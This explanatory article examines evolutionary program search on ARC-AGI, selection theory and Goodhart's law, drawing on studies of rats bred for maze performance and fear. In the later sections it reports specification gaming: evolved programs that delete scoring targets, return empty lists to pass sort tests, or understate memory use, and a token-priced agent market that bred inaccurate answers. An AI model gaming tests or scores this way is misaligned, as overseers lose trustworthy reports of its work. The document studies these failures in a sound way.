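An evolutionary solver evolves candidate programs for one puzzle at a time. It scores them on the example pairs, and the hidden output for the new input serves as a held-out test. As in the colour-matching task, many different programs can fit all the examples. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which presents the first fully symbolic evolutionary entry in the main ARC-AGI-2 contest, argues that evolutionary methods struggle with these puzzles partly because candidates with identical outputs are hard to distinguish.

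Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a puzzle in which every example grid has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test grid has a yellow line that doesn't reach the full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that searches for red fits every example but fails the test, while one that finds a dividing line of any colour and checks which side the pattern is on can pass.

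### One system step by step

Imbue, an AI company, represents each candidate rule as a Python function that turns one grid into another. For each puzzle, the population starts with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

In each round, the system draws parents at random, with better programs more likely to be drawn. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* (2026) explains that it first converts a program's fitness F into a weight on an S-shaped curve:

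s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(F − m)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the curve rises, with typical values from 5 to 20, and *m* is a midpoint that the system resets every round to a chosen percentile of the current scores. With *a* = 10 and *m* = 0.6, a program with a fitness of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, one with 0.5 gets 0.27 and one with 0.2 gets 0.02. Programs with few offspring receive a bonus, so a high scorer whose offspring keep failing gradually loses its advantage. Every program keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

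A language model then writes the offspring. Its prompt contains the examples, the test inputs, the parent program, and the parent's outputs with the wrong cells marked. The model describes the rule in English before it writes any code. The system sometimes requests a small correction and sometimes a completely different interpretation, which helps when the parent is based on the wrong rule. A quarter of the time, the prompt contains three parents, and the model tries to combine their rules. The system discards offspring that don't change the output for any grid.

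The fitness of each new program is

F = 0.90 · C + 0.07 · T + 0.03 · S

C measures correctness on the examples, with partial credit for each correct cell. Imbue scales it so that returning the input unchanged earns 0.2 and a perfect output earns 1, including a bonus of 0.1 for getting every cell right. T, the transfer score, is a reasoning model's judgement of how well the program will apply to the test inputs. S, the simplicity score, is higher for short programs with few fixed numbers or colours.

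Suppose two programs solve all the examples of the dividing-line puzzle, so that C is 1 for both. The one that searches for red gets, say, 0.2 for transfer and 0.5 for simplicity, which gives a fitness of 0.929. The more general one gets 0.9 and 0.8, for a fitness of 0.987. The difference comes entirely from the transfer and simplicity scores, which make up the last 10% of the formula, and mostly from the transfer score, a language model's estimate of whether the rule will carry over. Imbue's system can therefore select the rule over the lookup table, but largely because a pretrained model rates the more general program higher.

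The search stops once two programs exceed a target score, or after 16 rounds. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each puzzle, so the system submits the two highest-scoring outputs that differ from each other.

### Scores and costs

Imbue ran the same system with three language models on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The fourth column of the table shows the gain in percentage points divided by the share of puzzles that the model failed on its own.

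| Model | Alone | With evolution | Gain as a share of failures | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

The choice of model mattered much more than evolution. Evolution raised Kimi K2.5 to the level Gemini 3 Flash reached without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without evolution scored far higher than the other two models with it. Evolution also corrected a larger share of the stronger models' failures, perhaps because stronger models more often turn a nearly correct program into a correct one. Imbue did not report what each model would have scored if the same money had been spent on independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying more often.

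Earlier evolutionary systems scored much lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two verified ARC-AGI-2 results from September 2025. Eric Pang's system, which built up a library of Python programs, scored 26.0% at a total cost of $476. Jeremy Berman's scored 29.4% for $3,648. The best language models alone scored about 16% at the time.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that he evolved English instructions instead of Python because many ARC-AGI-2 rules depend on context in ways that lead to long, brittle code. Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions, and other instances of it followed each set on the example grids to score it. If no set was perfect, Grok-4 revised each of the best five separately. If that failed too, it wrote five more after seeing the best five together. Of the 40 candidates at most, 30 were independent first attempts, and selection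 acted no more than twice before the final choice.

All of these scores are now out of date as measures of AI's abilities. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on each of the first two versions at very low cost. In the contest results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with systems that can run offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best system scored 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

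ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It also scores efficiency. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a capable human to complete a level gets only 1% for it. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

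ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard software for running models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%. None of these results involved breeding a population of programs for each game. An evolved team of agents on the community leaderboard scored 12.3% on the public games in April 2026, at a cost of $5,300. In the same month, a single agent that kept notes on what it had confirmed scored 43.9% for $1,406.

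Evolutionary search can solve some ARC puzzles without any pretrained model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that searches for programs that compress a puzzle's data, without using a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 alone, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Its designers started the search with pattern-matchers drawn from the basic knowledge people bring to such puzzles. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, evolution produces more of the system, since the part that divides a grid into meaningful pieces evolves together with the program that transforms them.

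### What selection changed

A higher ARC score can reflect a better program for one puzzle, a better search procedure or a more able underlying model. In Imbue's and Berman's systems, selection changed only the program or instructions for the current puzzle. The model's weights stayed the same, people designed the search, and the search started from scratch on each puzzle. A program for the dividing-line puzzle may express an abstract rule, but it can't find the rule of any other puzzle. The model and the search together did the abstract reasoning that produced the program.

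Pang's growing library makes programs found for some puzzles available for others, so selection also affects the search procedure. But most improvements to search procedures come from people and may not generalise. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in hand-built software, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) is the clearest attempt to separate these contributions. It tests five models on 400 public puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. All results in the table except the single attempts come from a final search of 6,000 programs per puzzle.

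| Model | One attempt | 6,000 independent programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 revisions | Revisions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

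For the independent programs, the only selection was the choice of final answer. The system grouped programs by their output for the test grid and added up each group's accuracies on the examples, so more accurate programs counted for more in the vote. This vote alone raised scores by 5 to 17 percentage points over a single attempt.

Spending half the budget on revising promising programs added another 6 to 12 points. This is a reasonable but probably generous estimate of what repeated selection contributed, because the model also received feedback on which outputs were wrong when it revised a program. That feedback could have helped even if the system had chosen the programs to revise at random.

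Further training added 19 to 23 points, more than revision did for any of the models. Pourcel and colleagues trained the models on their own search attempts, including the failed ones. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose outputs match what the program produces. For each training puzzle, the researchers kept 25 of the most accurate programs and 25 of the least accurate, relabelled each as a solution to the puzzle it does solve, and trained the model on them. In a trial with the 14-billion-weight model, this mixture raised the share of training puzzles solved from 29.3% to 36.5%, compared with 34.7% after training only on correct programs.

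Selection affected the model's ability in this system indirectly, by determining which programs the model learned from. Ordinary training then changed the weights. The improvement carried over to new puzzles. After training on a separate set, the smallest model solved 33.0% of the test puzzles, and extra training on the test puzzles, without their answers, raised this to 36.3%.

However, much of the smallest model's improvement probably came from learning to imitate larger pretrained models. It reached 33.0% only after learning from programs that all five models had written over several rounds. A version that learned from its own programs at an earlier stage reached 19.9%.

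The table doesn't count the computation used in the training rounds, but Pourcel and colleagues report that one round of training still beat search alone when total computation was equal. Without training, the smallest model's score stopped rising after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle.

A population that contains a correct program is of limited use if the system can't identify that program. Across the five models, the share of puzzles for which at least one program gave the correct output was on average 9.5 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. This gap is a practical consequence of the ambiguity in the colour-matching task, where the examples can't always distinguish a correct rule from a wrong one.

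Comparisons outside ARC give mixed results on how much breeding adds. In all four areas that Gideoni and colleagues tested, at least one simple baseline matched or beat an evolutionary system on the same budget. But in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for dividing up a mobile network's capacity, evolution kept producing better programs over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. One possible reason for the difference is that Gideoni and colleagues' stronger baseline also showed the model earlier programs, which is part of what makes evolution useful.

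These systems also accumulate less selection than the word "evolution" suggests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the line of descent from the first program to the best one was usually short, so most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

A fairer test of Imbue's system would spend the same amount of money having the model write programs independently, then use Imbue's fitness formula to choose two answers. If this performed as well as the full system, the pretrained model and the scoring would explain most of the system's performance, and evolving the programs would have added little.

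## Why selecting on a score can change the wrong trait

A comparison with independent attempts shows how much breeding contributed to a higher score, but not which inherited trait changed. An avoidance score can rise because agents have become either more fearful or faster. Two equations from genetics help work out how much of the gain came from each trait.

### The Price equation

George Price's equation, from 1970, splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

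Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · δ)/w̄

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring, and δ is its offspring's average value minus its own. A bar over a symbol and E both mean an average over the population. Cov is covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative when they tend to leave fewer.

A trait's average changes because agents with more of it leave more or fewer offspring than the rest (the first term), and because offspring differ from their parents, for example through mutation or recombination (the second term).

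In the avoidance arena, truncation selection gave agents D and B 2.5 offspring each and the others none. D and B had an average flight distance of 6, compared with 3.6 for the whole population, so the first term is 2.4. The second term, the change due to mutation and recombination, is 0.6. For hiding time, the parents averaged 2.5 and the population 3.6, so the first term is −1.1, and the second is 0.3. Average hiding time therefore fell by 0.8, although the score included no penalty for hiding, because C, the agent that hid longest, scored lower than B and D. The first term is the same whether the association between hiding time and score is causal or accidental.

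The equation also explains why a neutral control is useful. When survival is random, the first term averages to zero over many runs, so a consistent change must come from the second term. For example, mutation may push the trait in one direction.

### The breeder's equation

The Price equation describes a change after it has happened. To predict one, breeders need to know how much of the variation offspring will inherit. For a single trait, they multiply the selection differential S, the gap between the parents' average and the population's, by the heritability h²:

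Δz̄ = h²S

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from inherited differences whose effects add up. With several traits, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = Gβ

- Δz̄ is now a list of predicted changes, one for each trait.
- G is a square table. Its diagonal holds each trait's inherited variance, and the other cells hold the inherited covariance of each pair of traits.
- β is a list of selection gradients. A trait's gradient is how steeply an agent's relative number of offspring rises with that trait when the other traits stay the same.

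For two traits, the first one changes by

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, calls these two terms the direct and indirect responses. The direct response comes from selection on the trait itself. The indirect, or correlated, response comes from selection on the other trait and the inherited link between the two. A trait with a gradient of zero can therefore still change a lot. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, which applies the equation to wild red deer, describes G as deflecting the population from the direction selection favours.

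### A score made of capacity, display and luck

Suppose an experimenter scores agents for fear, and the score is the sum of three independent parts: a capacity, a display and noise. The capacity is wariness that lasts after the predator has gone. The display is crouching and trembling, which earns points whether or not the agent is wary. The noise comes from chance, such as where the predator appears. The capacity has an inherited variance of 1, the display has an inherited variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 4, so the score has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3.

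The experimenter breeds from the top 20%. In a large population with bell-shaped scores, this gives a selection intensity of about 1.4, meaning that the parents' average is 1.4 standard deviations, or 4.2 points, above the population's. A point counts the same whether it comes from capacity or display, so both have a selection gradient of 1.4/3, or about 0.47. The predicted changes are:

- capacity: 1 × 0.47 = 0.47
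- display: 4 × 0.47 = 1.87

The offspring score about 2.33 points higher than the previous generation, and display accounts for 80% of the gain. The remaining 1.87 points of the parents' advantage came from luck, which the offspring do not inherit.

Longer or repeated trials would reduce the noise but would not lower display's share of the gain. Without noise, capacity would rise by 0.63 and display by 2.50, which is still 80% of the total. Most of the gain is in display because display has most of the inherited variance.

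An inherited link between capacity and display can make the result better or worse. The link could be negative in a small network, for example, if the neurons that produce trembling cannot also store a memory of the predator. The next table gives the changes after one generation for different covariances.

| Inherited covariance | Capacity | Display | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.84 | +2.11 | +2.95 |
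| 0 | +0.47 | +1.87 | +2.33 |
| −1 | 0 | +1.59 | +1.59 |
| −1.5 | −0.29 | +1.43 | +1.14 |

With a covariance of −1, the direct and indirect responses of capacity cancel, and below −1 the agents lose capacity. The score rises in every row, so an experimenter who follows only the score would see progress.

### What changes over many generations

These calculations assume that many genes affect each trait, that their effects add up, and that the traits follow a bell curve. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes these assumptions as standard in models of this kind. The calculations also assume that mutation does not favour either trait. In evolved networks, effects often do not simply add up, because the effect of one connection depends on the others. This matters less when agents reproduce by copying, because offspring inherit whole combinations of connections. Recombination breaks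 up these combinations, which makes the equation less accurate.

The prediction covers only one generation because selection changes G. An agent can reach the top 20% with a lot of capacity or a lot of display, so parents with less of one tend to have more of the other. Suppose the two traits start out independent and the parents copy themselves exactly. In the next generation, the variance of capacity falls from 1 to 0.91, the variance of display falls from 4 to 2.61, and their covariance falls from 0 to −0.35. A second round of selection then raises capacity by about 0.30 and display by about 1.21. Both gains are smaller than in the first round, but display still accounts for 80% of the total gain.

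In later generations, the outcome depends on mutation. There are probably far more ways to make an agent tremble than to make it remember a predator, in which case mutation would keep supplying more variation in display than in capacity. But the display may reach a maximum. Once every agent trembles all the time, trembling no longer affects which agents reproduce, and differences in capacity have more effect. Continued selection may therefore eventually produce the capacity, provided that it hasn't already removed the agents that had it.

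### Why the winner is partly the luckiest

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, as probably happened with Gideoni and colleagues' evolved scaffolds. With the variances above and no covariance, luck is expected to account for 4/9 of an agent's lead over the average, and capacity for 1/9. The winner's lead depends on how many agents the experimenter tests.

| Agents tested | Winner's lead in points | Part due to capacity | Part due to luck |
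|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.62 | 0.51 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 7.52 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 10,000 | 11.55 | 1.28 | 5.14 |

Testing 10,000 agents instead of 10 adds about 0.8 points of capacity and 3.1 points of luck to the winner's score. On a retest, the winner's score will drop by about 2 points if it was chosen from 10 agents and by about 5 if it was chosen from 10,000.

Besides retesting an animal, breeders can look at its relatives, which share genes with it but not the chance events that affected its score. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes how Rundquist bred rats for running in a wheel. For four generations, Rundquist mated the most active rats with each other and the least active with each other, regardless of how active their parents had been. Over 15 days, fourth-generation males averaged 143,000 turns in the active strain and 129,000 in the inactive one, a difference that could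 easily be due to chance. Rundquist then bred within family lines, and in the fifth generation the averages were 141,000 and 31,000.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail like this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

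Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The winner's luck is another example, as is display's 80% share when display and capacity are independent. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example above, the correction counts one ninth of an agent's lead as capacity. This keeps the experimenter from overestimating the winner, but it does not help them choose a better one, because dividing every agent's lead by nine leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing a better one requires more information, such as a second test or the scores of relatives.

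In extremal Goodhart, strong selection takes the population out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary agents, those that stay farther from the predator may well be warier, but the agents with the highest counts may be those that circle the wall at top speed and ignore the predator. Measuring the correlation in the first generation would not reveal this, because no such agents exist yet.

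Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to score answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, in biology, selecting on one trait changes another only as long as the same genes affect both, so the second trait stops responding if this inherited covariance breaks down.

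In adversarial Goodhart, agents actively manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that this was not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies. However, an agent can benefit from a flaw in a test without having a strategy, because selection will copy any agent whose score the flaw happens to raise.

### When a better score means a worse agent

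In most of these examples the goal still improves, only more slowly than the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) asks when selection on a score does active harm. It treats the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak, and agents with higher scores still tend to be better. The effect can become strong when extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower values of the goal. A very high score then most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary value of the goal.

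In a simpler case than a power law, one agent in 1,000 has a trick worth 100 points that has nothing to do with capacity. Among 10,000 agents, about ten have the trick, and they take the top places with only average capacity. The ten agents ranked just below them have about 1.1 points more capacity than average, so at the top of the ranking a higher score predicts lower capacity. The winner has an expected capacity of about 0.5, lower than that of the winner among 100 agents without the trick.

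Repeated selection quickly makes a rare trick common. If offspring inherit the trick and the top 20% breed, each round multiplies its frequency by five until every parent has it. Ignoring mutation, the share of agents with the trick rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5%, and reaches 100% after the fifth round. Testing a sample of 100 agents at the start would probably have missed it.

The simple model assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is often wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* removes that assumption. In the last row of the covariance table, the error depends on the goal, and capacity falls even though every part of the score follows a bell curve. This harm is easier to detect in advance because the score and the capacity are negatively correlated from the first generation, which an experimenter with a separate test of capacity could discover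 before breeding any agents.

### A market that bred worse calculators

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is a clear example of a correlated response in language-model agents. In the market described earlier, agents paid a fine for every wrong answer. The researchers also ran a market in which wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit of currency for every token (piece of a word) they produced. Any answer, right or wrong, still earned 100 units.

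Each of the three conditions had ten runs of 25 rounds with 20 agents, and all used the same sets of questions. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts had access to the payment rule. The next table shows averages for the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
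| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens cut accuracy from 37% to 10%, although accuracy itself had no effect on what an agent earned. In the breeder's equation, the selection gradient on accuracy was zero, and the whole fall was an indirect response to selection on token use. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents, because the model gets more of these problems right when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection did not create it.

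The correlation of 0.82 only approximates the inherited correlation that the equation requires. It uses each agent's average over its lifetime, which is unreliable for agents that lasted only a few rounds. But the agents differed only in their prompts, which their offspring inherited in reworded form, so a large part of the correlation was probably inherited.

The evolved prompts fit this explanation. In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection there was also severe. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The average agent still spent 160 units to earn 100 at the end, so the pressure to write less remained.

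Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, which makes the result for the market with fines harder to interpret. The rise of 29 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but the control had only ten runs, so a rise that large should not be dismissed. If it was real, it came from the rewording of prompts rather than from selection, so it belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

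The control probably overstates how much rewording contributed in the market with fines. It replaced two agents per round, whereas the market with fines averaged 0.74 bankruptcies per round, so the control's prompts were reworded more often. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the control, but token use was not, so selection may not have contributed to the rise in token use.

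The control matches the token market more closely, because bankruptcies in that market averaged 1.99 per round. Rewording alone seems, if anything, to have raised accuracy, yet selection for answers that used few tokens left it 57 percentage points below the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the fall in accuracy to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward without doing the intended task, but rightly point out that their agents had no reward to pursue and no feedback to learn from. The market still used a poor proxy, because it paid for any answer when a customer would presumably want a correct one. It also charged for tokens, so agents could earn more by using fewer tokens per answer, even if the answers were wrong.

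The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, which the researchers chose because they knew written reasoning helps with it. It shows that a correlated response can ruin a useful trait within 25 rounds, but gives little evidence of how often this happens. The researchers suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. This would show whether selection could find prompts that are brief and accurate, or whether length and accuracy are too closely linked in this model for that.

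### Rats bred to run a maze

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades earlier with animals. In 1927 Robert Tryon began breeding rats for performance in a maze. According to Hall, each of the 142 rats in the first generation ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon mated the best rats from the best litters with each other, and the worst from the worst litters. After seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" strains hardly overlapped, and further selection made little difference.

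Tryon measured his rats unusually carefully, using a mechanical device to put them into the maze and an electric recorder to count their errors. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* gives this as one reason to reject the later suggestion that the strains differed only because their handlers expected them to. The breeding clearly changed something inherited, and it was natural to think this was intelligence.

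L. V. Searle tested that idea in a 1949 study that compared the two strains on many other tasks. The bright rats were more strongly motivated by food and the dull rats were more afraid of the maze's mechanical parts, but the bright rats were not better learners in general. Much of what Tryon had bred was therefore hunger and calmness in one particular apparatus. According to Hall, Tryon had already observed that the dull rats were more upset inside the maze and the bright rats were more upset outside it.

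The strains also differed in how they approached problems. Krechevsky gave rats from both strains a task with no solution and recorded what they tried. As Hall describes it, the bright rats mostly chose by position and the dull rats by visual cues, while unselected rats used both about equally. A preference for position would help in Tryon's maze, which rats could probably solve by learning a sequence of turns, according to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. In later experiments with about 100 descendants of the two strains, the "dull" rats were consistently better at telling visual patterns apart.

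Even the difference in maze learning depended on how the rats grew up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised some rats in cages full of objects and others in restricted surroundings. The bright and dull strains performed at the same level in both settings, because the enriched cages improved the dull rats' learning and the restricted surroundings impaired the bright rats'. Tryon had kept conditions constant for years, which made selection more accurate but also meant that the strains were known to differ only under those conditions.

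### Rats bred for fear

Hall bred rats for emotionality, a trait closer to the fear score in the example. Each rat spent two minutes a day for 12 days in a brightly lit enclosure, and its score was the number of days on which it defecated or urinated. The first generation averaged 3.86. The average rose to about 10 by the ninth generation in the emotional strain, while the nonemotional strain's average fell to 0.46 in one generation and then fluctuated.

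Defecation is a reasonable proxy for fear in rats, but it also depends on the gut. Broadhurst later bred the Maudsley strains on a similar score, which, according to *The genetics of neuroticism*, was thought to reflect both the central nervous system and physiology elsewhere in the body. A rat with a sensitive gut, or an agent that trembles, could be selected as a parent without being especially afraid. The two Maudsley strains separated within a few generations, but this rapid response is not evidence that fear was what changed.

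Hall's strains also came to differ in aggression, which nobody had selected for. When Hall and Klein put pairs of male rats together, 15 rats from the nonemotional strain started 326 attacks and 15 from the emotional strain started 68. The nonemotional rats' attacks were also about twice as severe. This may be a correlated response, if the same genes reduce fear and increase aggression. But Hall had only one strain of each kind, and small inbred strains can differ in almost any trait by chance. Breeding several pairs of strains separately, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their ten runs, would show whether selection for calm rats reliably produces aggressive ones.

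## Loopholes in tests and simulators

The token market charged for tokens exactly as its designers intended, and selection still ruined the agents' accuracy. Many experiments fail for a plainer reason: the test or the simulated world has a fault, and some agents benefit from it. In the avoidance arena, three kinds of fault could produce high scores without fear:

- The fitness function may reward the wrong outcome. If the program counts a dead agent as out of the predator's reach, an agent that starves at once gets nearly full marks.
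- The simulator may contain an error that pays. If an agent that pushes into a corner slips through the wall, it can sit safely outside the arena.
- Agents may behave differently when the experimenter measures them. If the experimenter tests wariness only in a separate, empty arena, selection can favour agents that are wary there and nowhere else.

### Scores that reward the wrong outcome

Lehman and colleagues describe a loophole found by GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. A program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The tests didn't check that the output contained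 the same numbers as the input, a requirement too obvious to mention to a human programmer.

In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although all of them were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if it found no target. Competing programs therefore got perfect scores too, so the scores could no longer be used to select among them.

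Correcting a score to close one loophole may open another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, but they didn't jump either. They had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

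Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's test of learning scored agents reasonably but presented items in a predictable order. Agents met items one at a time and had to learn during their lives which were food and which poison. The researchers changed which items were edible every generation, so no agent could inherit the answers. Yet the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could use its last reward to decide whether to eat the next item, without looking at it. Randomising the order solved the problem. An avoidance test in which safe and dangerous trials alternated would have the same fault.

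### Errors that pay

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that advanced time in small steps. To save computation, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator could detect a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back up, which gave the robots extra energy and let them vibrate quickly across the ground.

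In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving programs better scores for causing less mechanical stress. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress from a landing that would have been disastrous.

Experimenters fix the errors they know about, so the remaining loopholes are hard to list in advance. Lehman and colleagues recommend watching the evolved behaviour regularly instead of relying on scores.

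### How often this happens

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32. The anecdotes show how loopholes work and that they occur in many kinds of experiment, but not what share of experiments they affect, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The collection may make loopholes seem more common than they are, since the call asked for surprises, or less common, since researchers usually fix such faults and publish only the final, successful run. Lehman and colleagues think badly specified scores are probably the most common source of surprise, and suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they encounter surprises.

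Loopholes seem to be common in systems that evolve programs with language models, though here too few studies count them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls them a frequent failure, even though a separate agent checked the experiments for known loopholes beforehand. One user's evolved program had redefined the "length" of a list. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for discarding entries from a language model's working memory. A program that did nothing scored well because the scoring code didn't check how many entries it had kept.

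*Vulcan* (2025) evolved fifty rules for deciding what to remove from a computer's cache, and all fifty understated the extra memory they used for each stored item. The fifty cases are not independent, because all the rules came from one search in which the language model saw earlier high-scoring rules. Selection also cannot have favoured the fault over an accurate alternative if every rule had it, so the model that wrote the rules evidently kept introducing it.

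### From simulation to real robots

Even a simulator without an error as gross as Feldt's can mislead evolution, because every simulator simplifies the world and evolved agents may come to depend on the simplifications. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance on a real robot the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it for a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot, mainly because the simulator modelled foot slippage poorly.

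The researchers also compared the simulator with the robot across the range of gaits, using 5,500 trials in each. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. Evolution in simulation instead selected gaits that scored higher by relying on the simulator's errors. A human engineer who knew the simulator's weak points would have avoided gaits that depended on them, but selection on simulated distance does not exclude such gaits.

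One remedy is to add noise, which makes a simulator's quirks less dependable. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The simulated sensors and motors had either no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. The researchers did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, then judged how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, scoring it out of 10.

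| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores from few runs, but two of the controllers show what went wrong. One that evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it strayed off this route and, being "blind" on one side, hit obstacles. A light-seeking controller that evolved with double noise came to depend on it. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were both slightly too low to drive it forward, and it advanced only when noise happened to raise them. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

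*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) cites an early finding that too much noise is better than too little, because it encourages more general solutions. The Khepera scores offer little support for this, since double noise did slightly better than no noise on one task and slightly worse on the other.

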